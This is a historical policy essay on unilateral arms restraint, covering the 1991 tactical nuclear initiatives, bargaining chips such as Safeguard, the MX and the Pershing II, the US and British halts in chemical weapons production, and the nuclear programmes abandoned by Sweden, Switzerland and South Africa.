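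Economic need made the cuts more attractive. Vitaly Katayev, an official who dealt with the defence industry, calculated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles. Bidgood and Revill think such savings may have won over some of the doubters. Katayev's paper is dated 16 October, eleven days after the speech, so his figure cannot have persuaded them, though officials presumably already expected some savings. Savings were not always decisive. The leadership seriously considered giving up all its strategic bombers, which would have saved more, but the defence minister, a former air force officer, refused.

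Both countries had also nearly finished modernising their strategic forces, which fits the theory that states cut weapons once development has levelled off. Bidgood and Revill are cautious about how much this mattered. They report that the Soviet Union was developing no new strategic missiles, which is hard to reconcile with Gorbachev's cancellation of one. The 1991 Gulf War was probably more important for tactical weapons. It showed that the United States could hit targets precisely with conventional weapons, so the United States and its European allies had less need for nuclear ones.

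In 1985, Reagan's officials dismissed Gorbachev's test moratorium as a publicity stunt, even though Reagan had a day's notice of the announcement. Gorbachev had only a few hours' notice of Bush's announcement in 1991, so advance notice does not explain much of the difference in response. Bush did handle his announcement more carefully. An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev in person, and Bush then telephoned to ask for his reaction. Gorbachev was somewhat cautious but agreed that Bush could publicly express optimism about the Soviet response.

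Trust between the two leaders mattered more than the call. Bush had dealt with Gorbachev since 1985, first as vice president. They had signed START I less than two months earlier, and their governments had worked together against Iraq after it invaded Kuwait. The same call from Reagan in 1985 would probably not have had this effect.

Gorbachev was probably following Bush, at least in when he made the cuts and how many of the weapons he destroyed. The Soviet tactical arsenal would still have shrunk a lot without Bush's speech, because the country was short of money and breaking up. But the cuts might have come more slowly, and more of the warheads might have stayed in the new republics during the most dangerous months.

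### Russian compliance and the weapons that remain

The initiatives included no verification measures, and the two governments soon disagreed about what they had promised. American officials took "central storage" to mean sites far from the ships and aircraft that could carry the weapons, while Russia counted any store run by the defence ministry's nuclear department, even one at a naval base. In 2007 the general in charge of that department said Russia no longer deployed tactical nuclear weapons on surface ships and submarines, but could put them back if necessary.

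At first the two sides sent each other detailed reports on their progress. The Russian reports became less and less informative, and eventually the exchange stopped. From 1997 Russia and NATO also exchanged the percentages by which they had cut their weapons, but this ended after NATO's war over Kosovo in 1999.

Russia told other governments in 2004 that it had cut Soviet tactical weapons by 75 percent and had almost finished. Six months later it said the 1991 initiatives were a gesture of goodwill that no longer bound it. The cuts apparently continued. Sokov and Potter think Russia most likely completed them two or three years after this statement, about four years after the United States. The United States had missed its original deadline of 1998 and finished in 2003. In 2018 the Russian Foreign Ministry unexpectedly said the initiatives were still fully relevant. Russia has never published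 how many weapons it started with, so nobody outside its government can check the 75 percent.

Koch doubts Russian compliance more than Sokov and Potter do, but she reports that everyone she interviewed for an earlier study of the initiatives considered them a success. One of their reasons was that the United States had been willing to make its cuts alone. This is a fair defence of Bush's decision, although it does not show that Russia kept its commitments.

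The most serious complaint is that Russia still has a large tactical arsenal. By Handler's figures, Russia had about twice as many tactical weapons as the United States in 2001, and in 2012 the analyst Igor Sutyagin estimated its active stockpile at 1,000. Russia has since built more missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, including the land-based Iskander, and some of the missiles' bases have storage for nuclear warheads, so it could return tactical warheads to service without building an entirely new force.

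Russia probably did not keep a large tactical arsenal to exploit the American cuts. During the Cold War, NATO relied on tactical nuclear weapons to offset the Warsaw Pact's larger conventional forces. After the pact collapsed, Russia had the weaker conventional forces, so it would have had the same reason to keep tactical weapons even if the Americans had kept all of theirs.

Later American presidents tried to repeat the approach. In 2001 George W. Bush suggested that both countries cut their strategic weapons without a formal agreement. Putin was willing to match the cuts but wanted a treaty, and got a very short one in 2002. In 2013 Barack Obama proposed that the two presidents jointly declare a limit of about 1,000 strategic warheads each. Russia refused to go lower without discussing missile defence and long-range conventional weapons. Sokov and Potter explain that Moscow generally distrusts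 informal arrangements, which makes its quick response in 1991 look more like an exception.

### Russia's missile moratorium and its New START offer

More recently, Russia has offered restraint without a treaty. On 1 February 2019 the United States announced that it was leaving the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, accusing Russia of breaking it. The next day Russia said it would not deploy land-based missiles with the ranges banned by the treaty in any region until the United States did so there. That September Putin wrote to the leaders of several dozen countries and offered to discuss verification, and in October 2020 he proposed mutual inspections.

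The United States showed no interest in discussing the moratorium until early 2022, according to Stefanovich in Bidgood and Revill's study. It developed and tested its own missiles of these ranges and deployed some temporarily. American officials had little reason to trust Russia's promise about missiles when they accused Russia of secretly building one. Russia had displayed the disputed missile in January 2019 to answer the accusation, but the United States and most NATO governments ignored the exhibition.

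Russia ended the moratorium in August 2025. Stefanovich argues that it somewhat slowed the arms race in Europe while it lasted, because Russia made no significant deployments of these missiles between 2019 and mid-2025. That is possible, but Russia may instead have been unable to build enough of them. The American programmes do not look like an attempt to exploit the moratorium, since the United States had decided to leave the treaty before Russia announced it would hold back. Russia fired an Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile, in its war in Ukraine in November 2024, and stationed Oreshniks in Belarus in December 2025.

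In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the limits of New START, a treaty on American and Russian strategic forces, for a year after it expired the following February. The two governments reached no formal agreement to do so, and the treaty expired on schedule. In March 2026 Stefanovich wrote that both still seemed to be observing the limits informally, but a month was too short to show whether either government was holding back because of the other. Many people in Washington were already calling for the United States to reconsider the limits because of China's growing strategic forces, which Putin's offer did not cover.

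## Bargaining chips and the halts in chemical weapons production

In 1991 Bush gave up most American tactical nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union had agreed to anything, and Gorbachev matched most of the cuts. For the previous twenty years, American officials had usually argued against giving up weapons first. They treated weapons that the Soviet Union disliked as bargaining chips, to be built or kept so that they could be traded for concessions. This argument helped win funding for several nuclear weapons. In the 1980s it also helped end an 18-year American halt in making chemical weapons, in the same year that the Soviet Union said it would stop making them.

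### The case for holding out for a price

The argument against giving up a weapon unilaterally has three premises: the rival wants the weapon gone, it would make a concession to get rid of it, and it won't make that concession once the state has already given the weapon up. If all three are true, a state that acts alone loses a concession it could have had.

None of these assumptions always holds. A rival may not care about a weapon that is obsolete or that the other side's legislature is about to cancel. It may care about a weapon and still refuse to make a concession, because it can counter the weapon with less sacrifice than the concession would require. And a rival sometimes does reciprocate unilateral restraint, as Gorbachev did in 1991. The argument also assumes that the state holding the weapon will give it up for a good offer, which depends on its own generals and legislators as much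 as on the rival.

To compare the two choices, let *R* be what the concession is worth to the first state, *p* the chance of getting it in a trade, and *q* the chance that the rival makes the same concession after a unilateral step. Let *K* be the cost of holding the weapon until the talks end, including the harm from anything the rival builds in the meantime, minus whatever the weapon adds to the state's security. Holding out is the better choice when

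(*p* − *q*)*R* > *K*

Suppose, for illustration, that the concession is worth 10, and that a trade has a 50 percent chance of securing it and a gift has a 20 percent chance. Holding out for a trade then makes sense only if the harm from doing so is less than 3 on the same scale. People who favour bargaining chips tend to think a gift has almost no chance of working. Their critics tend to think a trade is less likely to work, and holding out more harmful, than governments expect.

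The argument still has advocates. In *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip?*, Cooper (2025) argues for gaining this kind of leverage over Russia and China in nuclear arms control.

### Missile defence, cruise missiles and the MX

In 1969 Nixon asked Congress to fund Safeguard, a system of nuclear-armed interceptors that would shoot down incoming missiles. Safeguard accounted for only $759.1 million of a military bill of more than $20 billion, but TIME called the debate the Senate's toughest fight over such a bill in memory. Opponents doubted that such a complex system would work and expected the Soviet Union to build more missiles to get through it. The Senate let the programme go ahead by a very narrow margin.

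According to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, Nixon and Kissinger at first wanted Safeguard to be a real, if limited, defence against accidental or small launches. Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official who campaigned for the system, liked it both as a defence and as a bargaining chip. Its role as a bargaining chip became more important after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969.

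In January 1970 the State Department thought that delaying Safeguard's second phase would do little harm to the talks as long as construction of the first phase continued. But if Congress rejected the second phase, the department thought, the Soviet incentive to negotiate limits on missile defence might shrink "almost to the vanishing point". The Soviet Union would be making concessions to prevent future interceptors, so Safeguard's value as a bargaining chip depended on Moscow believing that Congress would fund them. When senators voted on Safeguard again that summer, they therefore had to consider the talks as well as the system itself, and they approved it again.

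However, the United States was trading away something it probably could not have built, because Congress was never very keen on it. The American *Special SALT BriefNotes* (May 1972) admitted that the full system could not pass "under any circumstances" and that a smaller version with four sites tended to win support only as a bargaining chip.

The United States still got something in return. *Nixon and Arms Control*, an essay from the University of Virginia Press, describes how Moscow offered an agreement on missile defence alone in December 1970, which would have left its own missile programme untouched. Nixon held out for limits on offensive missiles too. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences, together with a five-year freeze on the number of missile launchers. This is decent evidence for the bargaining argument, although the freeze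 was a smaller concession than it looked, because it did not limit warheads and both countries went on to fit several to each missile.

Cruise missiles were a less successful bargaining chip. In 1973 Kissinger encouraged the Pentagon to develop long-range cruise missiles, partly to have something to trade in the next round of talks. The armed forces had shown little interest before then, but they soon found uses for the missiles and resisted giving them up. Limits on cruise missiles are also hard to verify, because nobody can reliably tell a missile's range or type of warhead by looking at it or watching a test flight. The missiles became one of the most disputed subjects in the second round of SALT.

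Supporters of the MX, a large missile with ten warheads, used the same argument in the 1980s. Critics said a Soviet first strike could destroy it in its silo. In 1983 a commission under Brent Scowcroft, later Bush's national security adviser, recommended that the United States deploy 100 of the missiles, partly because cancelling them would weaken American negotiators. Congress eventually paid for 50. START I, signed in 1991, cut the heaviest Soviet missiles by half. The MX may have helped to achieve that cut, but the treaty let the United States keep every MX it had deployed. A later treaty that would have eliminated them never came into force, and the United States finished retiring them in 2005 without getting anything in return.

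Bresler and Gray (1977) had already criticised this pattern in *The bargaining chip and SALT*, arguing that chips acquire supporters and are then not traded. This is plausible because a new weapon brings contracts and jobs, officers write it into their war plans, and a president who has told Congress that the country needs it will struggle to explain why the country can now do without it. Scoville (1977), a former CIA official, complained that bargaining had become the most effective justification for weapons of doubtful military value. He added that technology outran the controls because talks took so long.

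Another problem is that the rival can build bargaining chips too. If both sides insist on equal forces and each builds extra weapons to trade, neither gains an advantage in the negotiations, and the extra weapons stay in both arsenals. Safeguard did not stay in the American arsenal, largely because so few people in Congress wanted it.

### The missiles of 1983 and the treaty of 1987

The best case for bargaining chips is NATO's response to the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that the Soviet Union began deploying in the late 1970s. It could hit any capital in Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983, and to negotiate over American and Soviet missiles in the meantime. Of the 572, 464 were ground-launched cruise missiles and 108 were Pershing IIs, which could reach Soviet territory from West Germany within minutes. In 1981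 Reagan offered to cancel them all if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and similar missiles.

Soviet leaders refused, and millions of Western Europeans protested against the deployment. When the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet negotiators walked out. Four years later Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

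All the premises of the bargaining argument seem to hold here. Soviet leaders badly wanted the Pershings out of Germany, and the Soviet Union gave up more than two missiles for every American one. If NATO had given in to the protesters in 1982, it would have had no missiles of this kind to offer. The United States also completed the trade, which was easier because Reagan had publicly stated his terms six years earlier.

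The timing makes it hard to tell how much the American missiles mattered. They arrived in 1983, and for more than a year the Soviet Union responded only by boycotting talks and deploying more missiles of its own. Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev came to power. As late as the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, he refused to settle on these missiles unless Reagan also accepted limits on missile defence. He dropped that condition in February 1987. His priorities had changed in those four months, though nothing about the Pershings had. He wanted better relations with the West and lower military spending, and he regarded the SS-20 as his predecessors' mistake. He later cut troops and tanks without any American concessions in return, so he might have withdrawn many of the SS-20s anyway.

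Gorbachev probably would not have destroyed all of them by 1991 without getting something in return, since his generals disliked the treaty even with the American missiles included. The American deployment let him show the generals that the United States was giving up missiles too, and it largely decided what the deal covered. But the same missiles had won no concessions from the previous Soviet leaders, so they worked only once a leader in Moscow wanted to settle. Offers can therefore have the same limit that Evangelista found for friendly gestures in the 1950s.

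### Britain's decision of 1956

Chemical weapons provide a separate test, because Britain and then the United States stopped making them without a deal. In 1956 a British cabinet committee decided to end nerve gas production and abandon the country's ability to wage chemical war. A pilot plant at Nancekuke in Cornwall, which had made nerve agent since 1953, closed the same year, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1990).

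Most of what Britain gave up was out of date. The Independent's *Britain comes clean on nerve gas*, which summarises the official 1997 declaration, lists half a million mustard gas artillery shells and 71,000 captured German nerve gas bombs that did not fit British aircraft. Cost was the main reason Britain gave up the weapons. Walker (2016), in *Britain and Disarmament*, attributes the decision to economic pressure and the demands of the nuclear programme. Ministry of Defence guidelines quoted in The Independent's *Cabinet defied over chemical warfare* describe the motive as economic "rather than the unilateral enthusiasm for arms control" that governments later emphasised.

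The ministers gave no immediate orders to carry out their decision, and reluctant officials took more than a decade to do so. Nancekuke kept making small amounts of nerve agent for defensive research until 1978, and the United States used some of the site's work to develop weapons as late as 1964.

Britain can hardly have lost a Soviet concession by giving up its old shells, since the Soviet Union had little reason to offer anything for them. The Soviet Union also had little chance to follow Britain's example, because the British government barely mentioned its restraint. The defence minister told Parliament in 1960 that Britain was not stockpiling chemical weapons, but Walker finds no clear official statement for much of the period. When news that Britain had no stockpile leaked in the late 1960s, ministries argued about how much the leak mattered. A government that keeps its restraint quiet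 may avoid looking weak, but it cannot influence its rivals that way.

By 1963 the government regretted the decision. Scientists had made new discoveries, intelligence about Soviet weapons had become more worrying, and NATO was rethinking its reliance on nuclear retaliation. Ministers agreed that Britain should again be able to retaliate with chemical weapons, but it never acquired them, because money was short and politicians did not want to be seen rearming with gas. William King's history of British nerve agent policy from 1945 to 1976 ends with the Chiefs of Staff abandoning their request.

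Margaret Thatcher's government secretly considered chemical rearmament in 1984. The Herald's *Thatcher mooted chemical weapons* reports that the defence secretary, Michael Heseltine, called NATO's weakness in chemical retaliation a "major gap" and thought the threat of a nuclear reply was not credible. Thatcher suggested that the government might be negligent if it did not rearm, but it still did not. Britain could tolerate the gap more easily than a country without allies, because its main ally still had chemical weapons.

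### The American halt and binary weapons

The United States stopped making chemical weapons in 1969 and did not resume for 18 years. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Chemical Weapons Are Needed to Deter Moscow's Poison Arsenal* (1986) claims that the United States stopped in the hope that the Soviet Union would stop too. This may overstate how deliberate the gesture was, because Heritage was campaigning to resume production and a failed appeal to Moscow suited its case. Nixon's only pledge on lethal chemical weapons was that the United States would not use them first.

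The halt was also narrow. The United States kept about 31,000 tons of chemical agent and went on designing new weapons. The most important were binary weapons. These shells and bombs carry two less toxic chemicals in separate containers and mix them in flight to form a nerve agent, so they are much safer to store and transport than shells filled with nerve agent at the factory. The army wanted them because its existing weapons were ageing and Americans no longer wanted nerve gas moved through their towns.

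Congress refused to fund chemical weapons production in the 1970s, partly to give negotiations more time. American and Soviet diplomats discussed a chemical ban during the Carter administration, but the Soviets would not accept serious verification. Reagan then asked for binary weapons. The Heritage Foundation's *Deterring Chemical War* supported him with a version of the bargaining argument. It argued that a modest new arsenal would serve as a deterrent and help prepare for a verifiable ban. Opponents in Congress thought production would start another arms race and damage the talks.

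In 1983 George H.W. Bush, then vice president, broke a tie in the Senate in favour of producing chemical weapons, but the House of Representatives blocked production. The next year Bush presented an American draft of a complete ban on chemical weapons in Geneva. Congress agreed to production in 1985, with restrictions. For example, it withheld $21.7 million for the artillery shell until October 1986 and required the Pentagon to meet three conditions first. The army began making binary shells in December 1987.

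Supporters of production argued that the halt had failed. *The Moral High Ground of Chemical Weapons Has Been a Loser* (1986), from AUSA, an association that lobbies for the army, said that neither the halt nor nearly two decades of negotiation had persuaded Moscow to stop production too. This was true at the time, but it does not show that resuming production earlier would have worked better. The record of Soviet production suggests that the halt made little difference either way.

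### Soviet production and the new nerve agents

Either Western governments greatly overestimated the Soviet stockpile, or the Soviet Union hid most of it. Leitenberg's *A History of the Soviet and Russian Chemical Weapons Program* (2019) gives American and British estimates of about 400,000 and 300,000 tons. In December 1987 Moscow said it had no more than 50,000 tons, and Russia later declared just under 40,000. Leitenberg suspects concealment, citing reports that Gorbachev had large quantities buried or dumped at sea in 1987 to bring the stockpile closer in size to the American one, and a Russian chemist's claim that the real stock was ten times the declared figure. The true total remains unknown because nobody has been able to count anything that was buried.

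The Soviet Union kept producing chemical weapons after 1969, though perhaps slowly. In a declassified assessment, *Soviet Chemical Warfare Agent Production Program*, the CIA estimated output at only a few hundred tons a year but warned that the factories could make far more. At 300 tons a year, 18 years of production would total 5,400 tons, a small part of even the declared stock. If the CIA was right, most Soviet chemical weapons were made either before the American halt or during a period of much faster production that the estimate does not describe.

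The more serious development was a secret research programme called Foliant, which Soviet leaders approved in May 1971 to find nerve agents that were more toxic, more stable and easier to make. Its chemists produced hundreds of related compounds, now known as Novichok agents. Developing them broke no treaty at the time, unlike the expansion of the Soviet biological programme after 1972. In March 1983 a second secret decree ordered binary versions made from ingredients that resembled ordinary industrial chemicals, so that inspectors under a future ban would not recognise them.

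What is known of the motives suggests that the programme was a response to weapons the Americans were still developing, although its start 18 months after they stopped production makes it look like exploitation of the halt. Leitenberg reports that the 1983 decree was meant to catch up with three American binary weapons. Vladimir Uglev, a chemist in the programme, gave a similar explanation for the work of the 1970s in an interview published by the news site see.mv. Leitenberg also raises the possibility that Foliant was a response to the American nerve gas deception of the 1960s.

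Soviet leaders therefore had no reason to think that the United States had left the competition. It had stopped filling shells with old agents, which it already had plenty of, while its laboratories worked on the next generation and Congress debated the results in public. The case provides little evidence of how the Soviet Union would have responded to a halt that also covered development.

### The agreement of 1990 and the Chemical Weapons Convention

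The deadlock ended within a few months of 1987, after almost two decades.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1985 | Congress approves binary weapons, with conditions |
| April 1987 | Gorbachev announces the end of Soviet chemical weapons production |
| August 1987 | The Soviet Union accepts inspections at short notice, with no right of refusal |
| October 1987 | Foreign experts visit the Soviet chemical weapons site at Shikhany |
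| December 1987 | The United States starts making binary weapons |
| September 1989 | The two governments agree to exchange data on their stockpiles |
| June 1990 | They agree to stop production and cut to 5,000 tons each |
| January 1993 | The Chemical Weapons Convention opens for signature |

Supporters of the binary programme could fairly point to the timing of Gorbachev's halt. He announced it after Congress had approved the new weapons and before the army had made any, when he had most to gain from heading them off. Soviet officials plainly wanted the programme stopped. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets See New U.S. Chemical Arms as Threat*, the general commanding the Soviet chemical troops warned that it could "torpedo" the Geneva negotiations. This bargaining chip also did not turn out the way Bresler and Gray described. The United States gave up production in 1990, perhaps because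 binary weapons had never had much support in Congress.

But the Soviet Union did not make its largest concession in exchange for the binary weapons. It accepted inspections in August 1987, removing what the Federation of American Scientists calls a critical remaining obstacle to a ban, and the United States went ahead with production four months later. Gorbachev was also making concessions on other weapons. He had just dropped his main condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and the following year he announced his troop cuts. The binary programme may explain some of his interest in chemical weapons, but it cannot explain a change of policy that went well beyond them.

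*Laying Down the Chemical-Arms Sword*, an opinion piece published in The Christian Science Monitor days after the 1990 agreement, treated the deal as a vindication of Congress's efforts to stop production. Those efforts did keep the new arsenal small and left the United States with less to give up. But the long American halt does not explain Soviet behaviour well, because Moscow kept producing chemical weapons for almost all of it and announced its own halt only when the American one was about to end.

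The change in Moscow best explains the progress toward a ban. Leitenberg thinks the 1989 accord would never have happened without Gorbachev, and Soviet negotiators' resistance to inspections throughout the 1970s supports his view. The end of the Cold War left both countries with large stocks of dangerous chemicals they now had little use for. In May 1991 Bush dropped an American demand to keep a small stockpile until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined the ban. Negotiators finished the text in September 1992, and the convention came into force in 1997. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and allows inspections of both military sites and civilian factories.

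Gorbachev's change of policy had limits. The Soviet Union built a pilot plant for Novichok agents in Uzbekistan in 1986, and in April 1991 Gorbachev secretly awarded the Lenin Prize to three leaders of the programme. The Soviet Foreign Ministry hinted that American production might force the country to make binary weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Disclose Size of Chemical Arms Stockpile*, but Soviet chemists were already working on them. At Shikhany, the Soviet hosts displayed mostly older weapons and insisted that there were no other types.

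The bilateral agreement of 1990 never fully took effect. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile under the convention in September 2017, but it never declared the Novichok agents. Russian authorities jailed the chemist Vil Mirzayanov after he revealed them in the early 1990s. By the time his disclosures attracted attention abroad, negotiators had settled the convention's lists of chemicals for inspectors to look for, and no government wanted to reopen them. In 2018, after a Novichok attack in the English city of Salisbury, the British government said that Russia had produced and stockpiled small quantities of the agents within the previous decade.

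## Nuclear programmes given up by Sweden, Switzerland and South Africa

Sweden, Switzerland and South Africa all ended nuclear weapons programmes. Sweden stopped before building a bomb, Switzerland hardly got beyond studies, and South Africa built six bombs and took them apart. Britain could manage without chemical weapons partly because its American ally still had some, but Sweden and Switzerland were neutral and had no allies, and South Africa was increasingly isolated in the 1980s. None of the three was racing a rival of similar strength, so their cases are weak evidence of how rivals respond to restraint, though they are more useful for understanding how governments stop such programmes and what it takes to prove that the weapons are gone.

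### Sweden's plan for 100 bombs

Weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Sweden's military leaders asked the new national defence research institute how the country might use the technology. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*, by the historian Thomas Jonter (2019), describes how the institute then worked on weapons while a government-controlled company developed reactors that could serve both civilian power and a bomb. The goal was 100 tactical nuclear weapons. In 1954 the supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for nuclear weapons, mainly to use against an invading army but also to deter one.

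Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, at first favoured acquiring nuclear weapons, but the issue split his Social Democratic party and he kept postponing a decision. In 1958 parliament allowed only "protection research", meaning research on defending the country against nuclear attack. Jonter (2001), in *Sweden and the Bomb*, found in declassified files that the defence research institute overstepped this limit at least twice. In 1960, for example, it obtained detailed plans and costs for producing plutonium. Nixon's later exception for defensive research on germ weapons left similar room for ambiguity.

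Jonter argues that Sweden had the knowledge to make a bomb as early as 1955, but it was still years away from having one. In 1965 military planners expected to need five and a half years between a decision and production. Sweden had no plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The institute used about 0.7 kilograms of plutonium in all its research, while planners had assumed that each bomb would take nine or ten kilograms.

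Sweden's programme was practically over by 1966, when the government refused to pay for preparations for production. It formally ended in August 1968, when Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections.

### Switzerland's thirty years of studies

In July 1958 the Swiss government declared that the army needed the most effective weapons, including nuclear weapons, to protect the country's neutrality, but it did not intend to be the next country to get them. *Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament* (Stussi-Lauterburg, 1996) quotes a senior official who told the Swedish ambassador that Switzerland would acquire nuclear weapons only if the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain lost their monopoly. Voters rejected a constitutional ban on nuclear weapons by almost two to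 one in 1962, and the next year they rejected a proposal to require a referendum on any decision to buy them.

The Swiss programme ended more because of money than because of the voters. In November 1963 planners estimated that uranium bombs would cost 720 million francs over 35 years, and plutonium bombs almost three times as much. In April 1964 the government asked parliament for another 576 million francs, on top of the original 871 million, for 100 Mirage fighters that planners also wanted to carry the bombs. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the government had misled parliament, and the order was cut to 57 aircraft. The army had just asked for 20 million francs for nuclear work, but the government agreed to pay for only one specialist.

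Switzerland signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and ratified it in 1977. The Swiss National Museum's *Plans for a Swiss atomic bomb* (2019) says it signed under pressure from the superpowers. A committee continued to study how Switzerland could be a "threshold" country, able to build a bomb if the treaty collapsed and Germany armed itself. The committee met only 27 times in 19 years and had a budget of less than 68,000 francs for 1970 to 1972. Its members repeatedly discussed how to buy natural uranium, but none mentioned that the government already had five and a half tons in storage, which a magazine had reported in 1958. In 1988 the committee asked the government to dissolve it.

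### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa had plenty of uranium and developed its own method of enriching it, or raising its share of uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction. Its pilot plant delivered the first highly enriched uranium in January 1978. The starting date of the weapons programme is disputed. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that later dismantled the bombs, maintains that the programme was officially for peaceful uses of nuclear explosions, such as excavation, until about 1977. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, cites an American intelligence report that dates the weapons programme to 1973 and a statement by President F.W. de Klerk that dates it to 1974.

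In 1978 the South African government adopted a three-phase strategy. First, it would neither confirm nor deny that it had the bomb. Second, if Soviet-backed Cuban forces in Angola threatened South African territory, it would consider secretly telling the United States and perhaps other powers, hoping that they would intervene. Third, if they didn't, it might announce the weapons or test one underground. The bombs were therefore meant mainly to influence Washington. Stumpf says the government never planned to use them on the battlefield because it expected massive retaliation. The strategy never got past the first phase.

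De Klerk took office in September 1989 and soon asked for a plan to dismantle the weapons programme. The enrichment plant closed on 1 February 1990, and technicians started taking the bombs apart that July. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991 but revealed only on 24 March 1993 that it had built bombs. It asked no other country to disarm in return. In Polity's *Background on the Role and Activities of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, its government later described South Africa as the only country to have "unilaterally destroyed its nuclear weapons capability".

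### Why they stopped

In the 1960s, many people expected dozens of countries to build nuclear weapons. In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite attributes their restraint mainly to American influence, which created a political climate that encouraged governments to hold back or reverse course. Sweden fits this explanation well. From 1960 the United States firmly opposed a Swedish bomb, and Sweden depended on the Americans for missile technology. The United States also sold enriched uranium, on condition that buyers not use it for bombs, at a price so low that Swedish power companies had little reason to use the reactors best suited to making weapons. Swedish officials suspected that Washington had set the price to discourage the use of those reactors, which the head of the American atomic energy agency denied.

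American pressure worked much less well on South Africa. In 1976 the United States stopped supplying fuel for a South African research reactor, even though the reactor was under international inspection. South Africa then made the fuel in the same enrichment plant that produced uranium for its bombs, so the cutoff gave the plant another use, whereas cheap fuel had made Sweden more dependent on the United States. In 1977 the superpowers spotted preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert and forced the government to abandon the site, but it approved the three-phase strategy the following year.

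Security is a more obvious explanation, and it probably contributed in Sweden and South Africa. In 1960 the US National Security Council decided to be prepared to help Sweden if the Soviet Union attacked it. Jonter found no evidence that anyone told the Swedes, but their commanders seem to have concluded that American nuclear weapons protected them anyway. South Africa's position improved when Cuba agreed in December 1988 to withdraw from Angola. Stumpf says the bombs were then superfluous and could even be a liability.

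Liberman (2001), in *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, finds that security only weakly explains the South African programme, because the threat was remote and nuclear weapons were of limited use against it. He interviewed dozens of people involved in nuclear policy and found some support for explanations based on security, the interests of the nuclear establishment, and international economic pressure, to which the government had become more sensitive. Secrecy strengthened the nuclear establishment, but politicians made the main decisions to build the bombs and to scrap them.

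The government may also have disarmed because white rule was coming to an end and it did not want its successor to inherit six bombs. The timing is consistent with this, since the enrichment plant closed the day before de Klerk lifted the ban on the African National Congress. However, political reform also made joining the treaty more worthwhile. Stumpf says the government had believed that joining would bring it little benefit while apartheid lasted. The dates therefore fit both motives, and officials had good reason to emphasise the treaty because it was the more flattering explanation.

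Cost is a better explanation for Sweden and Switzerland, although the bombs looked affordable. A 1962 Swedish study estimated that 100 weapons would take 5 percent of the defence budget over ten years, but other spending would have to be cut to make room for them. The army and navy expected most of the nuclear money to go to the air force, and the air force worried about losing its new fighter.

Public opposition also mattered in Sweden. Support for nuclear weapons fell from 40 percent in 1957 to 17 percent in 1965, after a long campaign in which the Social Democratic women's federation was especially active. Erlander's delays gave the campaign time to grow and gave Sweden time to become a leading advocate of disarmament at the United Nations, which would have made a Swedish bomb embarrassing. South Africa had no public debate because the government kept the programme secret.

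### Was there a rival that could respond?

The Soviet Union was the main threat that Sweden and Switzerland planned for, and it supported South Africa's opponents in Angola. But it built its nuclear arsenal mainly to face the United States and NATO. Its missiles would have been about as useful to it with or without 100 Swedish bombs, so Swedish restraint could hardly have led it to scrap missiles or build more of them. A Swedish bomb might have made an invasion of Sweden riskier, but that doesn't show that giving it up affected an arms race.

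South Africa had no nuclear-armed neighbour that could follow its example or exploit its disarmament. Other governments suspected that it had the bomb, but they did not know it was dismantling its weapons and so could not respond. By the time de Klerk announced the dismantling, the Soviet Union no longer existed and South Africa was negotiating a transition to majority rule.

Other countries without the bomb were more likely to react. American officials feared that if a peaceful democracy like Sweden built nuclear weapons, more countries would want them. The Swiss government said in 1966 that only a further spread of nuclear weapons would force it to decide whether to buy its own, and its committee monitored Germany. Swedish restraint may therefore have made Swiss restraint easier, but there is no direct evidence that it did, and the Mirage affair had already held back the Swiss programme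 four years before Sweden signed the treaty.

None of the three governments had to worry that a competitor would overtake it during a pause, the fear that led American officials to resist test halts in 1958 and 1985. Stopping was easier for them than it would be for a country in a close race. But Sweden still argued for a decade before it stopped, and Switzerland took three decades of dwindling studies, so a programme can last a long time without a rival to justify it.

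### Keeping the ability to restart

A country that gives up a nuclear programme still has its scientists. Levite uses the term "nuclear hedging" for a policy of not building nuclear weapons while keeping the means to build them fairly quickly, and he warns that some states that have held back may return to weapons. Swedish policy before 1968 amounted to hedging. Switzerland wanted the same option but spent so little on it that it remained mostly theoretical.

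After 1968 Sweden moved staff and equipment from weapons work into materials research, and by 1972 the institute had shut down its plutonium experiments. Many of its experts began working on disarmament. They still knew a great deal about bombs, but Sweden would have needed years to use that knowledge because it lacked reactors and plants designed for weapons production. *Sweden's Top General Sets Record Straight on Rumors Over Nuclear Weapons Program* (Allen, 2025) reports that the chief of defence, Michael Claesson, denies any plan to restart the programme.

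South Africa went further and told inspectors that it had destroyed every component of its weapons, along with the drawings and computer software, according to Nonproarchive's *South Africa* (2023). But it kept the highly enriched uranium, returning it to its Atomic Energy Corporation. This uranium is much harder to replace than drawings of a simple bomb, so most of the assurance that South Africa would not rebuild had to come from inspections.

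### How inspectors checked South Africa's declaration

Forden (2022), in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that disarmament is irreversible only if someone has verified it and something prevents the country from starting again. South Africa made verification harder by destroying its bombs before any outsider had counted them. The government appointed a retired academic to audit the work, but his word alone could not satisfy other countries. Destroying the drawings made rebuilding harder but also removed evidence of what South Africa had built.

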